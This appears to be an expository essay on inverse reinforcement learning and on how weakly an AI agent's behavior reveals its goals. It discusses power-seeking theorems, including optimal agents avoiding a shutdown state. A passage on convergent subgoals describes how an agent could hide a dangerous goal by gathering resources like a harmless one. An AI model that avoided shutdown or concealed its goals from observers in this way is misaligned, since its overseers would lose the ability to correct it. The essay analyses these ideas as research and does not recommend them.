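# Limits on Identifying an AI System's Goals from Behavior as Its Options Grow

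## The problem of reading goals from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its actions. Whether the agent is a commuter, a mouse in a maze or an AI system, several different goals can lead to exactly the same behavior. Watching the agent therefore narrows down its possible goals but usually doesn't identify a single one. How much uncertainty remains depends on what else the agent could have done, so the problem changes as the agent gains places to go, actions to take and things to care about.

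Amin and Singh (2016) give a simple case in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves around a grid with some walls. From every square, it takes the shortest path to one square, x, and stops there. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less than x, and pass through y whenever y is on a shortest path to x. Both goals produce the same path from every starting point, so watching the agent longer in that grid will never show which goal it has.

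What looks like a person's goal may also partly reflect the options available to them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, points out that an apparent preference for staying home may come from childcare, transport the person cannot use, or missing activities. An observer who is wrong about the options will probably be wrong about the goal too, which is why the formal treatment begins by writing the options down.

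### A corridor with three squares

An agent is in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The squares are the states and the moves are the actions. The number of states, n, and the number of actions in each state, k, are both 3. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action; in this corridor every move succeeds. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor make up the environment.

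A reward function assigns a number to each state, to each pair of state and action, or to each transition from one state to the next. It is the formal stand-in for a goal. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in each state. The value of a state s under a policy π is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

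Suppose γ = 0.9, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in C and nothing elsewhere. Staying in C forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Starting from B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and starting from A is worth 8.1. The best policy is to walk right and stay in C.

Suppose an observer knows the environment, sees the agent walk to C and stay there, and wants to infer the reward function. The reward is still 0 in A and 1 in C, but the reward in B is an unknown r. Staying in B forever would be worth 10r, and moving on to C is worth r + 9, so an agent in B moves on as long as r is below 1. An agent in A has to cross B to reach C. The crossing is worth 0.9(r + 9), which is better than staying in A as long as r is above −9. Every r between −9 and 1 therefore gives the same policy. B could be almost as good as C, neutral, or so bad that the penalty for one step there is nearly nine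 times the reward for a step in C. With γ = 0.5 the range shrinks to between −1 and 1, because a less patient agent will accept only a smaller penalty in B to reach C.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the general problem. An observer sees a policy that an unknown reward function produced in some environment, and must infer a reward function as similar as possible to the true one. The consistent set is the set of all reward functions that would produce the observed behavior. It is often called the feasible reward set, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026).

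Some reward functions consistent with the observed behavior differ only in ways that never affect the agent's decisions. Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes no optimal decision in any environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) therefore create the same incentives as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which result from subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3. A reward function counts as identifiable if unlimited data would recover it up to differences that never affect behavior. The rival explanations of the walk to x are not equivalent in this way, since an agent that values y would act differently in some other maze.

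A flat reward, which gives every state the same value and so contains no preferences, fits any behavior because it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues remove the ambiguity of scale by restricting rewards to non-negative numbers that sum to one, but this restriction still allows the flat reward. They warn that a solver may return it.

More data of the same kind cannot help an observer distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the observer's data have the same distribution under both reward functions, so no estimator that uses only those data can tell them apart.

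A route planner can succeed with a reward function that is not the drivers' own. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model with 360 million parameters that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. According to Skalse and Abate, whether the inferred preferences are the true ones does not fundamentally matter for imitating an agent, but it is crucial for finding out what the agent wants.

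### Two models of how goals lead to behavior

To infer a reward function from a policy, the observer has to assume a behavioral model, which describes how the agent turns goals into actions. The two main models both use Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterward.

An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

Real people slip, get tired and lack information. A softmax agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities exponential in their value:

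$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a')\right)}$$

The positive number β sets how strongly the agent favors the better action. As β grows, the softmax agent's behavior approaches the optimal agent's.

The choice of model changes what the observer can learn. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a softmax agent in square B of the corridor moves right 63% of the time, stays 26% and moves left 11% if B gives no reward. If B gives a reward of 0.5, it moves right 52% of the time, stays 33% and moves left 14%. An optimal agent would move right every time in both cases. The observer can learn how much better one action is than another from the softmax agent's suboptimal choices, which an optimal agent never makes.

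Skalse and Abate distinguish agents that compute Q as if they will act perfectly from the next step on from agents whose Q allows for their own future randomness. An agent of the second kind may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections, because a single missed connection would make that route slower than the direct train.

Economists derived the same softmax formula from different assumptions. As Rawat and Rust explain, the agent in the economists' version always picks its best option, but its choices look random because its payoffs depend partly on passing circumstances that the observer cannot see. In the machine learning version, the agent has a direct preference for randomizing. Both versions give identical choice probabilities, so even knowing those probabilities exactly would not tell an observer whether the agent always picks its best option.

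### Four ways for options to grow

An agent's option space consists of its states, its actions and the outcomes it can reach. "More options" can mean several changes to this space, with different effects on what an observer can infer about the agent's goals.

Adding a state, such as a new square D, lengthens the corridor and brings one more unknown reward and one more place to watch the agent choose. Allowing a new action, such as jumping two squares at once, adds no squares, but the agent now rejects one more alternative with every choice, which gives the observer an extra comparison.

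Adding more possible outcomes to each action is less helpful for identifying an agent's goals. Suppose the floor is slippery, so a move to the right can end in any of several squares, and the agent cares which one. The reward then depends on the transition, so there are many more reward values to find. But the agent chooses before it knows where it will land, so only the expected reward over the possible squares affects its choice. Skalse and Abate note that, for given transition probabilities, replacing a reward on transitions with its expected value for each state and action leaves every policy's value unchanged.

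A reward function can have many more parameters than the policy, which is all the observer sees. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 10 numbers if it depends only on the state, 40 if it depends on state and action, and 400 if it also depends on the next state. With 20 states and the same 4 actions, those figures become 20, 80 and 1,600. A policy for n states and k actions has n(k − 1) independent action probabilities, which is 30 in the smaller environment and 60 in the larger.

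The number of variables an agent might care about can also grow. Squares could be warm or cold, lit or dark, noisy or quiet. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of distinct states, so ten of them give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Adding variables also makes it necessary to determine which ones matter to the agent and which are merely correlated with those, a question that did not arise in the corridor. Answering it requires some knowledge of what causes what, but passive data can fail to distinguish among the causal graphs in a Markov equivalence class.

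### Count, share and free dimensions

The size of the consistent set can mean the number of goals that remain, their share of all goals, or the number of dimensions that stay free, meaning how many numbers in the reward function could still vary independently. A menu is enough to show that these measures can lead to different conclusions.

If an agent's goal is a complete ranking of k items, without ties, there are k! possible goals. When the agent picks its favorite of the k items, its pick shows only which item ranks first. The other k − 1 items could be in any order, so (k − 1)! rankings still fit.

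| Items on the menu | Possible rankings | Rankings that fit the pick | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 120 | 24 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 362,880 | 1/10 |

One pick from a ten-item menu rules out nine tenths of the possible rankings, compared with two thirds for a three-item menu, but it leaves far more rankings possible. The pick from the longer menu is more informative, but a full ranking of that menu contains much more information. Measured in yes-or-no questions, one pick from three items answers about 1.6 of the 2.6 that a full ranking requires, while one pick from ten answers about 3.3 of 21.8. An observer who only wants to predict the next pick from the same menu needs to know only the favorite.

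To count free dimensions, suppose the agent rates each of k items with a number instead of ranking them, which gives k unknowns. An optimal agent's pick gives k − 1 inequalities, because the favorite's rating must be at least as high as each other item's. These inequalities rule out some combinations of ratings, but every rating can still vary a little, so all k dimensions stay free. Each new item adds one more.

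A softmax agent that picks repeatedly from the menu leaves a very different set of possible ratings. If the observer knows β, the ratio of two items' frequencies gives the exact difference between their ratings. Only the ratings' common level stays unknown, which is one free dimension however long the menu is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give the general version of this count in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions, a reward on states and actions has nk numbers and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent values, so n stay free. The menu is the case of one state, n = 1. Infinitely many ratings still fit the softmax agent's picks, but they are a zero share of all possible ratings, just as a line takes up none of a room's volume.

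Share also has a weakness because it depends on what the observer thought possible beforehand. In the corridor, the agent's walk was compatible with any r between −9 and 1. If the observer had considered all values from −10 to 10 equally likely, half of the possibilities remain. If the observer had considered only values from −1 to 1, all of them remain, and the observer has learned nothing about B from the walk. Amin and Singh make this dependence explicit by defining the size of the set as its probability under a chosen distribution over rewards. If that distribution is uniform over a grid of points, their measure amounts to counting the points in the set.

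### Where the question came from

Economists encountered this problem first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) traces it to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on revealed preference, the idea that consumers' purchases reveal their preferences. Its revealed-preference method tests whether a dataset is consistent with maximizing some utility function, then estimates the set of utility functions that would explain the data. A hopeful result in this tradition, from 1978, shows that if utility never changes too steeply, a unique preference ordering remains in the limit of infinite data.

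In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and its constraints and looked for the criterion that the policy optimizes. They found solutions in some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the performance indices under which a given control law is optimal. He gave a full answer for linear systems with a single control and quadratic losses, and found that a stable law is optimal only if its feedback meets a certain condition at every frequency. A law that fails this condition is not optimal for any goal of the type he allowed, so the set of goals consistent with a behavior can be empty when the observer considers too narrow a class of goals.

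Russell (1998) introduced the question to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which Cao and colleagues credit with observing that the problem is ill-posed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, using a list of linear inequalities for finite environments. They used the word "degeneracy" for the large set of reward functions that remains, and proposed heuristics that pick the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. These heuristics don't rule out the other reward functions in the set.

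## What an optimal agent's choices reveal as options multiply

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives inequalities that exactly describe the set of reward functions consistent with an optimal agent's choices. The most useful measure of this set is its share of all reward functions, because the set is always infinite and its number of free dimensions usually stays at the maximum however long the observer watches.

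### The Ng-Russell condition

Suppose the reward depends only on the state. For each action a, the matrix P_a holds the transition probabilities: row s lists the chance of each next state when the agent takes a in s. The matrix P_π takes each row from the action that the policy π chooses in that state. The value of π, written as a vector V with one entry per state, is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever π leads:

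$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The entry in row s and column s′ of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s. Multiplying the inverse by R adds up the rewards of those visits.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics lecture, derives the rest from the requirement that π always pick an action with the highest value. If the agent takes action a for one step and then returns to π, it gets R + γP_aV instead of R + γP_πV. The reward R appears in both, because the agent collects it for being in the state, whatever it does next. So R cancels, and only the comparison between P_πV and P_aV is left. By a standard result of dynamic programming, a policy that no one-step deviation can improve is optimal. The policy π is therefore optimal exactly when, for every action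 a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

with the inequality holding in every row. That makes n(k − 1) comparisons, one for each action that the agent passes up in each state. In the three-square corridor there are six. They yield just two separate limits, −9 and 1, on the reward in B, and the others repeat these limits or are looser.

Each comparison is linear in R, so the reward functions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The consistent set contains the reward functions that satisfy every comparison. It is convex, which means that any weighted average of two reward functions that fit the behavior also fits. It is also unbounded, since doubling a reward function that fits gives another. Amin and Singh set a minimum and a maximum for each state's reward, which makes the set a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. A computer can search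 a convex polytope efficiently.

A constant reward fits any behavior because it makes every comparison an exact tie. If every state gives reward c, then every entry of V is c/(1 − γ). Each row of a transition matrix sums to one, so P_π and P_a both leave V unchanged, and (P_π − P_a)V is zero. Geometrically, the constant rewards form a line that lies on every boundary, and the consistent sets of all possible policies contain this line.

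### Two states, two actions

An agent lives in two states and can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. It has four deterministic policies. Under the policy "go to state 2 and remain", state 2 is worth R₂/(1 − γ) and state 1 is worth R₁ + γR₂/(1 − γ), so the difference is R₂ − R₁. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when R₂ ≥ R₁, whatever the discount factor γ. By symmetry, "go to state 1 and remain" is optimal whenever R₁ ≥ R₂.

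"Always stay" is optimal only if R₁ = R₂, because staying in state 1 requires that state 1 be worth at least as much as state 2, and staying in state 2 requires the reverse. "Always switch" is also optimal only if the rewards are equal, because leaving each state requires that the other be worth at least as much. If the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, half of all goals fit each of the two policies that settle in one state, and the share that fits each of the others is zero.

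If an agent always stays put, an observer who allows only state rewards has to conclude that it is indifferent. A more natural explanation is that the agent dislikes moving, but state rewards cannot express that goal because it attaches a reward to an action.

### One in a million, in forty dimensions

Once rewards can depend on both state and action, every deterministic policy is the unique best for some goal: give 1 to each action it takes and 0 to all the others. There are k^n such policies, since the agent picks one of k actions in each of n states. Each policy has its own region of reward space, and the regions fill the space except for ties, which take up no volume. If the observer sees the whole policy, the average share that remains is therefore

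$$k^{-n}$$

With 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,576 policies, so on average about one goal in a million remains consistent with the agent's choices. With 20 states, the share is about one in a trillion. Adding a fifth action to the 10-state environment reduces it to about one in ten million.

The actual share can be far from the average. In the two-state environment, with four independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the shares depend on how patient the agent is:

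| Policy | Share, state rewards | Share, state-action rewards, γ near 0 | Share, state-action rewards, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to state 2 and remain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 35% |
| Go to state 1 and remain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 35% |
| Always switch | 0 | 1/4 | 29% |
| Always stay | 0 | 1/4 | close to 0 |

A very patient agent almost never has reason to stay put in both states, because one is nearly always the better place to stay forever and the agent can reach it in one step.

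The count also assumes that the observer sees the agent's action in every state. Amin and Singh consider the more realistic case where the observer sees only trajectories, and so learns the policy only in the states the agent visits. A reward function then fits if at least one way of filling in the missing actions makes the whole policy optimal. Each unvisited state multiplies the average share of reward functions that fit by k. If the agent visits only 7 of the 10 states, the share is one in 16,384 instead of about one in a million.

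Despite these tiny shares, the agent's choices do not come close to identifying its rewards. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one policy among a million, but they must also constrain 40 separate reward numbers. That is at most half a bit per number, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In general, the ceiling with k actions is (log₂ k)/k bits per number. Adding states does not change this ceiling, but adding actions soon lowers it, to 0.33 with 10 actions and 0.07 with 100.

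Skalse and Abate give a recipe that generates everything in the consistent set, and it explains why no dimension disappears. In the case of state-action rewards it amounts to this. Choose any number ψ(s) as the value of each state. Choose any positive gap g(s, a) for each action that the agent passes up, and set the gap to zero for the action it takes. Then let

$$R(s,a) = \psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s')] - g(s,a)$$

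The observed policy is optimal for every reward function built this way. With 10 states and 4 actions, building one requires choosing 10 values, one for each state, and 30 gaps, one for each action not taken in each state, so all 40 numbers are free. The agent's behavior shows that the gaps are positive but not how large they are.

The size of the gaps is a large part of what people mean by preferences. Suppose two agents both go to state 2 and remain there, and set ψ to zero for both, so that each reward is minus the gap. The first agent loses 1,000 whenever it stays in state 1 and 0.01 whenever it leaves state 2. The second loses 0.01 whenever it stays in state 1 and 1,000 whenever it leaves state 2. Their optimal behavior is identical. But the first agent would much rather always switch than always stay if it starts in state 1, because it loses 1,000 at every step by staying. The second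 would rather always stay than always switch if it starts in state 2.

This is an instance of Skalse and Abate's Proposition 49. Unless the environment has only one state and two actions, some reward functions have exactly the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. With one state and two actions, a policy is just a probability of taking the better action, so knowing which action is better is enough to rank all policies. With a third action, the optimal policies no longer generally determine the ranking, just as a pick from the menu left the order of the other items open. They can still determine it in marginal cases, such as when two of three actions tie for best or when every policy is optimal.

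The proposition is stronger than it may look because it assumes the observer knows every optimal action in every state. A real agent may never take some of its optimal actions, depending on how it breaks ties. Skalse and Abate prove that in this case the observer cannot always recover even the set of optimal policies. They expect that two reward functions with the same optimal behavior can be far apart, since the two may have "wildly different policy orderings," but they don't calculate the distance.

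### Two doors

The count of k^n covers all of an agent's choices taken together. In practice, the observer sees them one at a time, and the early ones can provide almost no evidence about the agent's goals.

Suppose an agent stands before two doors. One leads to a single outcome. The other leads to a hall from which the agent can pick any of m outcomes. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the m + 1 rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the favorite, so a share m/(m + 1) of goals sends the agent through the larger door. Seeing it go through that door yields

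$$\log_2 \frac{m+1}{m}$$

bits of information. Once inside, the agent picks one of m equally likely favorites, which yields another log₂ m bits.

| Outcomes behind the larger door | Share of goals that choose it | Bits from the choice of door | Bits from the later pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.15 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.014 | 6.63 |

As options multiply, the full sequence of choices reveals more about an agent's goal, but the first choice reveals less. Suppose one door leads to 99 outcomes and another leads to a single outcome. If the agent takes the first door, the observer learns only that the single outcome was not its favorite, which rules out 1% of goals. If the agent takes the second door, the observer learns its favorite at once, gaining 6.64 bits, but only one goal in a hundred leads to that choice.

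### Why most goals favor the larger door

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that this pattern doesn't depend on doors or on independent draws. In the paper's running example, an agent at a junction can go left into one room, right into another, or into a shutdown state that it can never leave. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay forever, and the left-hand room has one. The paper defines an option as a pattern of discounted visits to states, the same quantity that fills the rows of the inverse matrix in the Ng-Russell condition. Once the states are suitably renamed, the agent has every option in the right-hand room that it has in the left-hand one, and more.

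Their theorems define "most" by shuffling which state gets which reward, which turns one reward function into another. Most goals favor going right if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffles make right strictly better as make left strictly better. The proof pairs each goal that favors left with one that favors right by swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms. The two doors work the same way, since m of every m + 1 positions for the highest reward are behind the larger door.

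Turner and colleagues prove two main versions. The first holds for every discount factor, but it requires that one part of the environment contain an exact copy of another and that the agent be unable to reach either part except through the action in question. They describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. The second version applies much more widely, but only to agents that maximize their long-run average reward, so only the state or cycle of states where they end up matters. Such agents tend not to end up in any given state when there are others in which they could remain. Shutdown is usually a state that the agent cannot leave, so for most reward functions the agent avoids it.

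They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, stripped of its usual score. In one position, going left kills the player at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's screens, an optimal player doesn't go left, even though almost none of these rewards resemble the real score. If the other directions led to a thousand screens where the player could remain forever, and the rewards were drawn independently, an observer who saw the player survive would learn at most about 0.0014 bits about its goal.

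The paper's title speaks of power, which Turner and colleagues define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best value the agent could get from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the value under an optimal policy. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state has a power of 2/3 if the agent can go from it to either of two places and stay there, because 2/3 is the average of the higher of two draws.

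The action that leads to more power is sometimes optimal for fewer goals, so the result is not true by definition. In a small environment described by Turner and colleagues, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. This can happen because power averages how well goals do, while the share of goals depends only on which move is better for each goal. The theorems need their structural conditions to rule out such cases.

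They also need a finite environment, full information about the current state, and an agent that acts optimally. An observer can read "most" as a statement about ordinary probability when the rewards of all states are independent draws from one distribution, because shuffling the rewards then leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the agent has two choices and one suits at least half of all goals, seeing the agent make that choice gives the observer at most one bit of information about its goal. This is the tightest upper bound the theorem guarantees. The much smaller figures in the table come from counting the outcomes.

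### The objection that trained goals are not random draws

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than shuffling rewards, and that some shuffles are more likely in practice than others. But they say it may still be hard to find the shuffles that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the point much more forcefully. It describes an agent at the same junction that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, and so shuts itself down. If the 3 were swapped with a 1 assigned to a state in the right-hand room, the agent would go right instead, but it maximizes its own values, not the shuffled ones. What it would do with shuffled values matters only if training could easily have produced them.

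Counting fails in the familiar case of neural network generalization. The overwhelming majority of functions that match a network's training data give nonsense on new data, but trained networks generalize anyway because training doesn't pick among these functions at random. One reply in the discussion of *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, a LessWrong essay that criticizes counting arguments, is that proponents of such arguments don't typically count functions in this way. If so, the comparison doesn't apply to their arguments, but it's still unclear what they should count.

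Thorstad's other objection concerns what counts as one option. In Thorstad's example, Dreamland replaces the shutdown state. It is a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, and by the theorem most goals now favor going there. One could accept this, but then designers could remove the danger just by offering agents a Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

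The share of goals that fits a choice depends on how the observer divides the world into outcomes, as well as on how the observer weighs the goals. In the two-door example, 90% of goals favor the larger door when it leads to 9 outcomes and the other door leads to one. If the observer divides that one outcome into 90 variants with separate random rewards, only 9% of goals favor the door with 9 outcomes. Seeing the agent choose that door would then yield 3.5 bits of information about its goal instead of 0.15, although only the observer's list of outcomes has changed.

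Two lines of reply keep the theorem's core but change its assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It finds that many decision procedures, from optimal to random to ones that learn from experience, are retargetable, meaning roughly that changing their parameters can redirect them toward other outcomes. Retargetability alone is enough to produce the tendency to seek power. The paper applies this result to what a learning agent would do in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. This answers the objection that real agents are never optimal, but the result still describes a tendency across parameter settings, which designers don't choose at random either.

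*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) addresses the objection about training more directly by considering only goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training. An observer of that training would have roughly the same information to work with. The paper then considers an agent in a new situation where it can be shut down. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can revisit leaves the training rewards unchanged, because neither state appeared in training, but it does change the agent's incentives. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once and can receive the other repeatedly, so a sufficiently patient agent will avoid shutdown if the revisitable state has the higher reward.

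This seems to be the best of the replies, because it doesn't depend on what fraction of all conceivable goals would resist shutdown. It also shows how little the training behavior established about the agent's goals. But it cannot give a reason to think that training is indifferent between the two goals in each swapped pair, so Thorstad's objection still applies in this narrower form.

The information in a choice is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the observer assigned to that choice before seeing it. If an agent with random goals can choose between one outcome and 99 others, seeing it avoid the lone outcome provides 0.014 bits. If the observer had good reason to think that training gives only one agent in a hundred a goal that avoids shutdown, seeing an agent avoid shutdown would provide 6.6 bits. So if the critics are right that trained goals are far from random, behavior that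 looks uninformative under the theorem could reveal a lot about an agent's goals. But the observer needs to know p, which depends on how training shapes goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the claim that power helps with most goals has some truth but may not predict much. In many situations, an agent's options can't be sensibly ranked by power, because each opens some possibilities and closes others. The paper argues that predictions are more reliable when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. This suggests that the choices that are easier to predict reveal less about an agent's goals. If one option promises control over nearly everything, almost any ambitious goal could explain why the agent took it. An observer can learn more from the choice when neither option gives more power, because goals may then divide more evenly between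 the two.

### Different ends behind the same means

Acquiring money, information and tools helps with many goals, as does staying in operation. Researchers call such subgoals convergent. Because agents with different final goals can share them, they limit what an observer can infer about an agent's final goal, even if the observer can follow every step it takes.

Suppose someone takes extra shifts, cancels subscriptions and opens a savings account. Each step is further evidence that she is saving money, but none shows whether the money is for a house, a lawsuit or a political campaign, because people with any of these plans would save in much the same way. How much a subgoal reveals about the final goal depends on how easily its products can be exchanged for other things. Savings can be turned into almost anything, but if she were buying seasoned spruce and violin pegs, it would be easy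 to guess that she planned to make a violin.

An observer will also see convergent subgoals more often than a list of possible subgoals would suggest, because agents most often choose the subgoals that reveal least about them. In the earlier example, one door leads to nine outcomes and the other to one, so the average door has five outcomes behind it. But nine out of ten agents go through the larger door, so the average agent goes through a door with 8.2 outcomes behind it.

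Even without deception, an agent with a dangerous goal and one with a harmless goal may act alike for most of the way toward their goals, because the best preparation is the same for both. This also makes it easier for an agent to hide a dangerous goal, since it can acquire resources as a harmless agent would and then use them for something else. It is an open question how much of the work toward a typical goal consists of this shared preparation. If most of it does, an observer learns the agent's goal only when the agent starts using those resources, which may be too late to stop it.

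Convergent subgoals provide some information about an agent's goals. For example, saving money is evidence against any goal that having money would damage. What an agent will sacrifice for a subgoal is more informative than the fact that it pursues it. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An observer would learn more about his goals from that refusal than from the fact that he draws a salary, which reveals little.

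A penalty for choosing the larger door shows how this works. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the larger door leads to nine outcomes and the other door to one, and going through the larger door subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward. An optimal agent then chooses the larger door only if the best outcome behind it beats the lone outcome by more than 0.5. This is true for 40% of goals, compared with 90% without the penalty, so seeing the agent choose the larger door yields 1.3 bits instead of 0.15. With 99 outcomes behind that door, the penalty raises the figure from 0.014 bits to just over 1. The observer learns more about how strongly the agent prefers something behind the larger door to the lone outcome, but no more about which of the outcomes behind that door it prefers.

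## What a noisy agent's choices reveal, counted in free dimensions

A softmax agent shows not only which action it ranks first but also how far behind the others are. In the three-square corridor, with β = 1, the softmax agent that gets a reward only in C moves right from B 63.0% of the time, stays 25.6% and moves left 11.4%. The natural logarithm of 63.0/25.6 is 0.90, which is how much more moving right is worth than staying. For any two actions a and b in a state s, the softmax formula gives

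$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

where λ = 1/β measures how noisy the agent is.

Each independent equation of this kind removes one dimension from the set of reward functions consistent with the agent's choices, whereas an optimal agent's inequalities usually remove none. The share of reward functions that remains is zero in an environment of any size, so the useful measure is the number of free dimensions.

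Noise would let an observer tell apart the two agents from the previous section that both go to state 2 and stay there. The first loses 1,000 by staying in state 1 and 0.01 by leaving state 2, and the second has these losses reversed. If both were softmax agents with λ = 1, the first would leave state 2 about half the time, while the second would almost never leave.

However, large differences in value take a long time to measure. With λ = 1, an agent takes an action worth 10 less than the best one about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best. The counts below assume unlimited data. Cao and colleagues note that an agent that can get from any state to any other will eventually try every action in every state as often as the observer needs.

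### One reward function for every value function

Cao and colleagues describe the consistent set for an agent that maximizes its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over its actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and log k if it takes all k actions equally often. This agent accounts for its own future randomness when it plans.

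In each state, the agent chooses the probabilities that maximize its average Q(s, a) plus λ times the entropy. The best probabilities follow the softmax formula, and the maximum they achieve is the value of the state:

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)$$

The sum on the right is also the denominator of the softmax formula. Replacing that denominator with exp(V(s)/λ) and taking logarithms gives

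$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

But Q(s, a) is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Every reward function that fits the behavior must have this form, with V as its own value function. The observer can get the logarithm from the agent's behavior, and γ and the transition probabilities from the environment, but can't get V from either.

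Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that V could be any function of the state. Suppose we choose any number v(s) for each state and put v in place of V in the formula for f. Then v is the value function for this f, which we can check by substituting both into the equation for the value of a state. The sum over actions becomes exp(v(s)/λ) times the sum of the action probabilities. Those probabilities sum to one, so the equation holds.

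No other function can satisfy it. Suppose the agent's true values were higher than v somewhere, and consider the state where the excess is largest. Any excess there comes from later states, so it is at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number when γ is less than 1. The same argument rules out values lower than v. With v as the value function, the softmax formula returns exactly the observed policy. Each choice of v therefore gives one reward function, and all of these reward functions fit the agent's behavior equally well.

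The recipe for optimal agents in the previous section had the same structure, with a gap g(s, a) in place of −λ log π(a|s). The observer could choose any positive gaps in that case, but here the action probabilities determine them.

To see how different the resulting goals can look, take the environment with two states where the agent can stay or switch. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the agent chooses state 2 as its next state 80% of the time, wherever it is. These are the reward functions for two choices of v:

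| State and action | Probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| State 1, switch | 80% | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| State 2, stay | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| State 2, switch | 20% | −1.61 | 8.39 |

With v = (0, 10), the agent loses 9.22 when it enters state 2 and gains 8.39 when it leaves. It still goes to state 2 because being there is worth 10 more than being in state 1, which makes up for the loss on entering. The rewards alone look like the goal of an agent that avoids state 2. With the second step discounted, the agent loses 1.67 on a round trip from state 1 to state 2 and back under both reward functions.

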